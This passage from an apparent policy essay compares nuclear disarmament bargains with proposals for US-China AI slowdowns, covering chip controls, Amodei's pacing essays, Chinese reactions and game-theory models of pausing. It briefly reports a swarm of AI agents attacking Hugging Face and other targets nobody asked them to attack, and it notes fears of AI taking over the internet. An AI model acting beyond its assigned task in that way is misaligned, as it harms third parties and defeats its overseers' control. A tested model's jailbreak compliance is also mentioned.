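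The United States believed North Korea had cheated. The deal required it to stay in the treaty and to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both had renounced enrichment plants. Pakistan's president later wrote that Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, and in 2010 the North Koreans showed a visiting American scientist a hall that appeared to contain about 2,000 of them. American critics of the deal concluded that Pyongyang had accepted the oil while switching to another way of making a bomb.

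North Korea argues that Washington failed to deliver first. Workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, so the reactors could not be finished until years after the 2003 target. Oil shipments were often late because Congress was reluctant to fund them. The two countries never opened the liaison offices they had planned, and the United States kept most of its sanctions until 2000 and never gave the formal assurance about nuclear weapons in the form it had promised. In January 2002 President Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

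The delays are documented, but the United States did not cause all of them. North Korea objected for months to accepting a South Korean reactor design. It also landed commandos from a submarine in 1996 and fired a missile over Japan in 1998, which made it harder to raise money for the reactors. The 2003 date was a target rather than a binding deadline. North Korea's secret enrichment was the more serious breach because it defeated the purpose of the deal.

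The size of that breach in 2002 is less certain. American intelligence officials later said they had only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed then. North Korea may have begun buying centrifuges as a hedge against American delay, or it may always have intended to cheat, and only its own records could show which. Either way, by ending the oil shipments over a programme that was probably years from producing a bomb, the Bush administration lost the freeze on a plutonium programme that could produce one within months. North Korea tested its first device in October 2006.

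### Action for action, and the dispute at Hanoi

On 19 September 2005, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes. The six governments were to carry out the agreement in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action".

The formula did not settle which action should come first. North Korea wanted a light-water reactor, and the six parties had agreed to discuss one "at an appropriate time". The day after the agreement, Pyongyang announced that it expected the reactor before it dismantled anything, while Washington held that it would discuss the reactor only after dismantlement. The same month, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and authorities there froze about $25 million.

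In February 2007, after the nuclear test, the six governments tried much smaller exchanges. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon for 50,000 tons of fuel oil, then disable the plants and declare its programmes for aid worth another 950,000 tons. American planners designed the disabling work so that repairs would take about a year. North Korea closed the reactor in July, after getting its frozen money back. In June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower on television, and in October the United States took it off the terrorism list.

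The exchanges stopped when they reached verification. The United States wanted inspectors to take samples, which could show how much plutonium North Korea had made, but North Korea would not agree to this in writing. It had received about three-quarters of the aid when it expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and began repairing the plants.

Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi in February 2019, when North Korea had perhaps a few dozen bombs. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted the parts of five sanctions resolutions from 2016 and 2017 that hurt the civilian economy. American officials replied that these were nearly all the sanctions that mattered. They wanted North Korea to give up its entire programme, including sites outside Yongbyon, and the meeting ended early without an agreement.

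Each side had a good reason to refuse the other's terms. If the sanctions had ended in exchange for Yongbyon alone, the United States would have given up most of its leverage while North Korea kept its bombs. Russia or China could then have vetoed any attempt to reimpose the sanctions, unless the deal had included a way to restore them automatically, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did. If Kim had handed over everything first, he would have been in the same position as Gaddafi in 2004. The principle of "action for action" did not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how much sanctions relief Yongbyon was worth.

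### Do small steps solve the commitment problem?

The three orders left each country in a different position at the moment it could no longer easily go back.

| | What it gave up, and when | What it had received by then | What others still owed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | All warheads, 1992 to June 1996 | Reactor fuel as the strategic warheads left, debt relief, dismantling aid | Respect for its borders, indefinitely |
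| Libya | Most nuclear equipment, January to March 2004 | An end to the travel ban | Most sanctions relief and normal relations |
| North Korea, 1994 deal | Use of its reactors, 1994 to 2002, but not the reactors themselves | Fuel oil, and reactors barely begun | Two reactors and normal relations |

Small steps clearly helped Ukraine in the fuel exchange, because neither side had much to gain by cheating on one month's shipment and each would have lost the rest of the exchange. In strict theory, the exchange should still fail. Nothing comes after the last shipment to enforce it, so both sides expect cheating there. That makes the second-last shipment effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. In practice, the final shipments were small, and Ukraine and Russia both wanted to stay on good terms with the United States, which was paying part of the cost.

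Shipping the warheads in stages could not secure Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders, because that promise had to hold long after the last train. Staging only postponed the commitment problem until Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. Russia broke its promise eighteen years later, so other causes mattered more than the 1994 schedule. Still, smaller shipments could not have solved the problem. Ukraine would have needed protection that did not depend on Russia's later goodwill, such as an alliance.

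North Korea avoided Ukraine's problem by never taking the irreversible step. That left the United States exposed instead, because it had supplied oil for eight years in return for a pause that North Korea then reversed within weeks. The pause was still valuable because North Korea never completed two reactors that, on American estimates, could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. Reversible steps can therefore be worth rewarding even when the last step never comes, provided the leader does not mistake them for disarmament.

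This kind of protection would be weaker in a halt to frontier AI. When North Korea restarted its old reactor in early 2003, the reactor worked about as well as it had in 1994, and the fuel rods were still there with their plutonium. A halted AI programme would become outdated even if nobody dismantled anything, so the rival would need its compensation, or the leader's matching limits, within months of stopping.

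## Proposals that China slow its AI work while the United States keeps its lead

People in American AI who want China to stay behind have mostly proposed restricting the chips China can get, widening the American lead, and doing most of the bargaining afterwards. This differs from Ukraine and Russia's trade of warheads for reactor fuel, which was possible because each wanted what the other had and both could count the shipments. The earliest versions of the American proposals, from 2024, did at least offer China something at the end.

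### The offers of 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that he expected AI far beyond human ability by around the end of the decade. He thought it would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to build a comfortable lead and approach China only once it was clearly going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology, while China would accept safety norms and rules against the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner thought China would agree because it would know it had lost. He thought the United States should want a deal because a losing government might try sabotage or an attack.

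Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar proposal that October in an essay called *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, delay its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be isolated and better off giving up the competition in return for the same benefits. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civil nuclear technology.

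In a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each with Nobel-level ability in every field. A share in the benefits of such AI would be worth far more than the power reactors that non-nuclear states got for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Both proposals delay China's compensation until the leader is strongest, which is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. The country that controls the ten million geniuses would decide every year whether to keep sharing them, and China could do little to punish it for stopping. Aschenbrenner answers that China would have no better option by then, but this works only if both governments can see that the race is over. A lead in AI is harder to measure than a stock of bombs, and in 1946 American military planners overestimated their own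 stock by a factor of nearly thirty.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, published a more concrete plan, *2028*, which describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a large advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has tolerated loopholes in its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

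To reach the first future, Anthropic recommends closing gaps in the chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, and promoting American AI abroad. It supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts, and says they are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage.

Almost nothing remains of the offer that the 2024 essays made to China. Anthropic expects a large lead to give Washington "significant leverage" to encourage Chinese cooperation on AI governance and trade, but it doesn't say what Washington should offer. It also doesn't name anything China could do to have the controls lifted, so the controls remain closer to brute force than to compellence.

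Anthropic may be right that a large lead helps in talks. The leader can wait, and the rival has more to gain from a settlement. But Baruch also thought the American monopoly on the bomb would persuade the Soviets to agree, and the Soviet government responded by building its own. A bigger lead lets the leader demand more, but it also makes the leader's promises harder to believe.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

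On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that American companies should slow down too. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

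Pacing, as he uses the word, doesn't mean stopping training. It means giving companies time to make each model safe and giving outsiders time to check. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company lets independent evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
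3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

The third step has four levels, which rise from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei models this on SALT, the American and Soviet talks of the 1970s that capped long-range missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

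At each of these levels the duties would presumably bind both countries, but the measures that would apply in the meantime are one-sided. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and the copying of American models. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as saying that a key part of pacing is keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible", to provide the breathing room it requires. He thought a global pause unlikely.

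The argument is that a company can slow down only as much as its lead allows. If American developers are a year ahead, they can spend a few months on safety and still be first. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei treats the size of the American lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow. On this view, every month that chip controls add to the lead is a month American companies could spend on safety without falling behind.

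Unlike the one-sided halts in the earlier cases, this proposal has the leader slow down first and voluntarily, as in a leader-first sequence, while also slowing its rival by force. China is not asked to consent until the third step, when it may be further behind.

### Part 2, and what slowing down costs

On 30 November, Amodei followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is mostly about American law. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He restated the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

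Under the proposed speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety research, and that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

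Amodei called that six-week delay very substantial, and a rough calculation supports him. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks would take away between a ninth and a quarter of it. A 90-day wait before each of two model generations a year would shorten the lead by as much as six months annually, if it delayed every generation by the full 90 days and China lost no time. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited, and Chinese companies that learn by copying American models would have less to copy. However, an American slowdown would slow China less as Washington got better at stopping the copying, which complicates the overall plan.

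In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argued that the fear that authoritarian states will develop powerful AI first is a reason to oppose a pause only if China doesn't join it. He wanted Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause that China did join. Mowshowitz presumed that Amodei would still oppose one because of AI's benefits and because Amodei believes companies can build it safely. If so, China would be right to conclude that even its full cooperation wouldn't halt American development.

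### Chip controls slow China without its consent

The American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a leading model and more to run it for customers. American companies design the best ones, and a few companies in allied countries manufacture them and supply the chipmaking machinery. By controlling sales of the chips and machinery, Washington can reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies and so slow their progress.

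Unlike a negotiated halt, this approach needs no treaty and no inspectors in China, because officials mainly have to watch their own side's exports. The leader does not have to trust a promise from Beijing or make one of its own. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that of the three critical resources of energy, talent and compute, China meaningfully lagged only in compute, specifically the ability to make AI chips at scale.

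Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened access. The second estimate assumes fewer leaks, so it does not measure the current gap.

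Chinese companies get around the export controls on a large scale. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. That was legal as of May 2026, because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use. Chinese developers also use "distillation", which means training their own models on answers collected in bulk from a stronger one. American companies say that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts to do it.

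Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was powerful but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. The deal set no limit on Chinese AI. In November 2026, however, new curbs were one source of strain between the two countries, and Amodei was backing three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) that would tighten the controls further.

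To offer China chips in return for restraint on AI, Washington needs to be able to withhold them and release them. It would lose that bargaining tool if it sold the chips for revenue or if a law forbade the sales. Export controls also give China a reason to build its own supply. Anthropic sees little evidence that this effort is succeeding, and notes that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is much more critical of the controls, and traces them partly to a belief that whichever country reaches human-level AI first wins everything.

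### How many months ahead?

Estimates of the American lead mostly fall between a few months and a year. In May 2026 Anthropic put it at "at least several months" and called such estimates necessarily uncertain. In November Amodei said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the performance of AI models, found around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the leading American models by about seven months on average since 2023.

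The first two figures both come from Anthropic, which would gain commercially from tighter controls because its expensive closed models compete with cheap Chinese ones. It is unclear which way this would bias its estimate, since a narrow lead makes the controls look urgent and a wide one makes them look successful. Epoch's figure is more independent and falls in the same range, which makes a lead of roughly six months to a year believable.

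"Months behind" usually means the time a Chinese model takes to match the test scores of an earlier American one. Scores exclude models that companies have built but not released, and they can overstate the ability of a model trained on its rivals' outputs. They also don't measure compute, where the American advantage is much larger. If AI starts to do most of the work of improving AI, as Amodei expects, the side with more compute could turn a seven-month lead into a far longer one, but if progress slows, the lead may come to matter very little.

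How long the leader could halt and stay ahead depends on its lead when it has to act. With a seven-month lead, American companies could not stop for a year and stay ahead if China kept going. That is why Amodei wants to lengthen the lead before relying on it.

### What Beijing said in September

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) observed that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. The foreign ministry was milder, calling for an "open, inclusive" approach without "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*.

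The state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. It also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. So the *Global Times* accepted that the danger existed and used it to argue for including China.

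The paper also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, made the central complaint, that Amodei accepts pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but openly wants to slow China down and widen the American lead in the meantime. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of the Shenzhen Institute, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

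Scholars at Fudan University also examined the commercial and political motives behind Anthropic's policy papers, and the gap between AI companies' safety claims and their concrete interests.

*China Daily*, the Communist Party's English-language newspaper, compared the American companies' proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". But it also said that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it looked forward to the planned safety talks. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Chinese standards bodies have also warned that AI may develop beyond human control.

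In these responses, the officials and commentators objected to the terms, and none argued that AI is safe enough to leave alone. That leaves more room for a bargain than the headlines suggest. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would accept in private, though they give a fair idea of what Beijing will defend in public. Public support for controls can also be insincere, as when Moscow professed support for controlling atomic energy while it was building a bomb.

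### What the two governments have agreed

Official US-China talks on AI predate Amodei's plan and are far more modest. In January 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok, and they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI that spring, which took place in Geneva in May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions, so the two sides were already arguing over containment at the first meeting. That November the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bill Bishop, in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, treats the Geneva meeting and the presidents' statement as a foundation for a permanent dialogue on risks that neither country can handle alone.

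The agreements Trump and Xi Jinping reached in September and November 2026 are similarly modest. They cover the channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in Part 2, and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

None of this limits development. A hotline is used after something has gone wrong, and a rule about military decisions governs how a model is used, whatever its size. Testing before release, which Bessent expects later talks to cover, could in principle delay a model, but only if the two governments agreed on what happens when a model fails a test, and they have not. Neither side gave up anything that would affect its competitive position, which probably explains why they could agree.

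The day after Amodei's essay came out, Trump explained his refusal to go further by saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, and soon afterwards called fear of AI a "hoax". Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

Washington has therefore adopted only the half of Amodei's programme aimed at China. It restricts China's access to chips, though unevenly, and rejects slowing down at home. A Chinese official looking at American policy rather than Amodei's essay sees an attempt to slow China and nothing that slows the United States, which makes Beijing's response easier to understand.

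### The danger of a Chinese lead

Anthropic's first argument for keeping the United States ahead is that AI would make repression easier. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and those people sometimes refuse. AI that did the watching would remove that limit. The Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass data collection against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, so AI surveillance would extend an existing practice.

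The military argument is that a government that controls a new model could put it to use in weeks, for instance to find weaknesses in another country's computer systems. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese state would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

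Both countries could agree to limit how fast AI improves itself, and China could secretly carry on. A country that cheats on a missile agreement has to build a lot of hardware before it gains much, so other countries have time to notice and respond. If AI can speed up its own improvement, a few undetected months might produce an advantage that nobody can reverse, and the other side would learn of the breach too late to punish it. German officers hid weapons work in the Soviet Union during thousands of inspections at home, and North Korea froze one route to a bomb while exploring another. Software would be easier to hide than either. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

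Those who make this case can also cite chip smuggling and distillation. The smuggling shows that Beijing either cannot or will not control its companies when the rewards are large, and a treaty would require that control. But this evidence does not show that Beijing would break an agreement it had signed and wanted to keep, because Chinese companies that evade American export law are breaking rules that China never accepted.

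Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also reports that, in tests by an American government body, a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those tests are good evidence about misuse by customers. But Amodei wrote out of concern about AI acting outside human control, and the most serious incident of that kind he describes happened at OpenAI. He acknowledges that Anthropic has had similar, less severe ones. The leader may still be the safer of the two, but its own incidents make it hard to ask a rival to take that on trust.

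### Why containment may defeat cooperation

Critics of these proposals accept that AI is dangerous and that China might cheat, but argue that chip controls make both problems harder to solve. Any agreement on the pace of AI would require China to reveal where its data centres are, how many chips they hold and what it is training. While Washington is trying to cut off China's chips, American officials could use that information to choose which suppliers to target, so China has a reason to hide it. Soviet leaders had the same reason for secrecy when the Baruch Plan proposed a survey of uranium mines.

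Even a limit that applied equally to both countries would hold China at whatever level the controls had left it, and the controls would continue. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China won't accept an arrangement that leaves it permanently second. Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident the other is constrained too. Controls with no stated end meet neither condition, though reciprocal terms might meet both.

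The *New Indian Express* supports the point with a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. The newspaper says Amodei's plan assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it by cutting China's chip supply. But in the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to believe that a catastrophe would be very damaging, and having fewer chips doesn't lead it to believe that. Persuading it would take shared evidence about the danger. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

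*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter to The Straits Times, noted that Amodei had called China authoritarian and a "grave danger" while hoping to see it at the negotiating table. It cited a study finding that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating with it, even against a common threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, partly to avoid regulation and win government contracts, and that this has damaged cooperation. Chinese officials who want to take AI risk seriously must do so while the best-known American advocate of caution is also calling for an embargo.

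Containment does not rule out all cooperation. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, yet the United States and the Soviet Union still concluded SALT and the INF Treaty. In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel within two weeks of Amodei's essay, with the chip controls in place. But the Cold War treaties limited weapons that both sides already had in quantity, so accepting the limits did not mean accepting second place. Technology controls did not determine who would lead in those weapons, but they might determine who leads in AI.

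The events of autumn 2026 can't settle the matter, because both presidents opposed a slowdown anyway. China might have refused any limit on its AI work even with unrestricted access to American chips. A better test would be for Washington to offer to relax a particular control in return for a particular Chinese limit that it could verify. Amodei's plan doesn't include such an offer, because it keeps the controls fixed during the talks.

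## When a rival that is behind would accept: two models and a worked example

Two game theory models help work out what a leader would have to offer a rival to make it stop, and when no offer would be enough. Both treat each country as a single player that cares only about its own payoff, so they can't predict what Beijing would do. But they show how much depends on the size of the lead and the danger of racing, and they give different answers on whether a bigger lead makes the rival more willing to stop.

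### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rival would stop pursuing one powerful technology, and the leader would share other technology with it.

In their model, two states play round after round. Each has a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader starts with more. In each round, a state can fund research, which may or may not produce a discovery. Any new discovery by the state in front might produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that rewards the winner and harms the loser in every later round. Neither state knows how far away the breakthrough is. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, and more so to a state that has them to itself.

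Without a deal, the two states race, or the rival drops out if it falls too far behind. But they can sustain a bargain without anyone to enforce it. The rival does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap never changes. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The leader reaches the breakthrough first and keeps it, so the rival gives up the main prize in exchange for a free and growing stock of tested technology.

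Whether both sides want this deal depends on the gap. If the rival is close behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is far behind, the leader has little to fear from a race and would rather keep its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a rival one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead refuses to share, so the deal works only when the gap is exactly two. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

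The effect appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a rival would keep researching however far behind it was. If they are worth less, a rival that is far behind stops, sometimes without any sharing. If they are worth too much, the two sides reach no deal, whatever the gap between them.

High stakes can make an agreement to halt more likely. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the rival would stop at any distance behind the leader, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to make concessions to avoid one.

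They also tested a version in which the leader pays the rival money. This deal often fails because the leader keeps pulling ahead while the rival is halted. Once the rival was too far behind to mount a serious race, the leader would stop paying. The rival can foresee this, so it would start racing before that point. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Sharing technology avoids it because the rival stays close enough to threaten to restart.

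The model probably makes restarting too easy. In the model, a state that has done no research for ten rounds makes discoveries at the same rate as one that never stopped, whereas real laboratories lose engineers when they stop work. The leader must also be able to share older AI without helping the rival towards the breakthrough. The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that it can, since Stafford and Trager acknowledge evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

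American policy currently does the opposite, because chip controls and the effort to stop distillation are meant to keep even older technology from China. Trump's H200 offer was closer to the model, except that it did not require any restraint.

### Four parameters and four outcomes

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when two states would choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. It comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

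Each state either races or pauses. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers chose after looking at surveys of AI experts. Four parameters determine the result:

- the capability gap, Δ;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, where 1 equals the value of winning safely;
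- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The rival will pause alongside a leader that has paused when

*C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1*

Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.2 and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning. The rival then pauses if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.8 times as bad as winning is good. The leader's threshold is much lower, and it will pause even if the rival keeps racing once *C* passes about 0.27.

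These thresholds produce four outcomes. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the rival sprints to overtake it. In "Trust", each state would pause if it were sure the other would, and in "Safe Harmony", both pause even without that assurance. With the numbers above, both states race when *C* is below 0.27, only the leader pauses when it is between 0.27 and 1.8, and both pause when it is higher. Trust occurs only when the two states are nearly level.

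None of the four is a one-sided halt. In this model the rival is always harder to persuade, because it gains more by cutting corners. If the other side pauses, racing raises the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent but raises the leader's only from 80 to 89 percent.

A bigger lead makes the rival less willing to stop. At σ = 0.2, the rival's threshold rises from about 0.8 when the two states are level to 2.5 when the leader is almost certain to win. The New Indian Express used the model to argue that chip controls would not persuade China to stop. Under the formula, controls that widen the gap would even make China less willing to stop.

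That result assumes that only the winner creates risk, so a rival that races and loses does no harm. It also assumes that a state that pauses can still win. When both pause, the leader keeps its 80 percent chance of getting the full prize, and would get it safely. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to a delay for safety work than to an open-ended halt, and the leader gives up very little by accepting it.

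Lowering the winner's advantage helps more. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the rival's threshold drops from 1.8 to about 1. Compensation would work similarly, by making it less bad to lose.

Roussel and colleagues think pausing is becoming more attractive because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, and they cite open letters, polls and new safety institutes. Most of the opinion data is American, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and American concern did not stop Trump from rejecting a slowdown. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more cautious. It says the model shows only that a pause need not be against a state's interests, and does not predict one.

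### A worked example

Neither model directly compares the two deals that matter most here, a halt by the rival alone and a halt by both. An invented example can compare them with simple arithmetic.

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −50, a catastrophe −200 to each side, and a safe mutual halt 0. If both race and there is no catastrophe, the rival wins one time in five. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both race, 10 percent if only the rival halts (the leader can then take more care) and 2 percent if both halt.

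In a race, the leader's expected loss from catastrophe is 0.2 × 200 = 40. In the 80 percent of cases without a catastrophe, the leader wins four times in five, which adds an expected 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50) = 56. So a race is worth 56 − 40 = 16 to the leader. The table gives the other values, and those for a more dangerous version in which the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in a race and 20 percent if only the rival halts.

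| | Leader | Rival | Leader, higher risk | Rival, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 16 | −56 | −38 | −92 |
| Only the rival halts | 70 | −65 | 40 | −80 |
| Both halt | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

In the first version, the rival refuses to halt alone, because −65 is worse than −56. The leader refuses a mutual halt, because it would give up 16 for −4. So they race, although the rival would be far better off if both stopped. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that when one side is the favourite and the danger is fairly low, that side can prefer a race to a mutual pause.

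Compensation can change the rival's answer. Suppose the leader promises to share enough of its winnings to cut the rival's loss from −50 to −20. Halting alone is then worth −38 to the rival if the leader keeps the promise and −65 if it doesn't. The rival does better by halting than by racing if it thinks the leader is more than one-third likely to keep its word.

The required trust falls as the compensation grows. In this example, the compensation multiplied by the chance of receiving it has to exceed 10. The rival would break even with a guaranteed 10 or a one-in-six chance of 60. If each point the leader gives up is a point the rival gains, the leader could give away up to 60 of its 100 points and still do as well as in a race. The leader can therefore offer enough, and the difficulty is making its promise believable.

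A rival that doubts the danger needs a larger payment to halt. If it thinks the risk is 5 percent in a race and 2.5 percent if it halts alone, it needs a guaranteed payment of about 25. Convincing it that the danger is real would cost less than paying it more, but that requires evidence it trusts.

In the more dangerous version, both sides prefer either kind of halt to a race but disagree about which kind. A one-sided halt gives the leader 40 and the rival −80, while a mutual halt gives each −4. A leader that can credibly refuse everything except a one-sided halt might get it, but the rival can likewise threaten to refuse everything except a mutual halt.

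A mutual halt would also need enforcing, since the leader could gain by quietly continuing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for when a mutual halt holds without enforcement. With these payoffs, it would hold only if a state developing AI alone faced about a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good, a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

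Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to doubt that greater danger would stop a race. He models states deciding when to deploy powerful AI once a race is under way. A catastrophe would hit both states whichever one caused it, so it does not affect either state's choice between deploying now and waiting. A greater danger therefore deters neither state and only widens what he calls the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A Lowy Institute article makes the same point, saying that both governments would treat the danger as a fixed cost of competing.

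The example gives a similar result if the rival's halt does nothing to reduce the risk. The rival then always prefers to race, even when the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent. The disagreement is therefore about how much safer the leader would become if nobody were chasing it. If the leader used the halt to develop faster, the rival would gain no safety by stopping.

Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the winner's prize. Prize-sharing is much like the compensation above and depends on the same trust that the winner will pay.

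### How the gap grows during a halt

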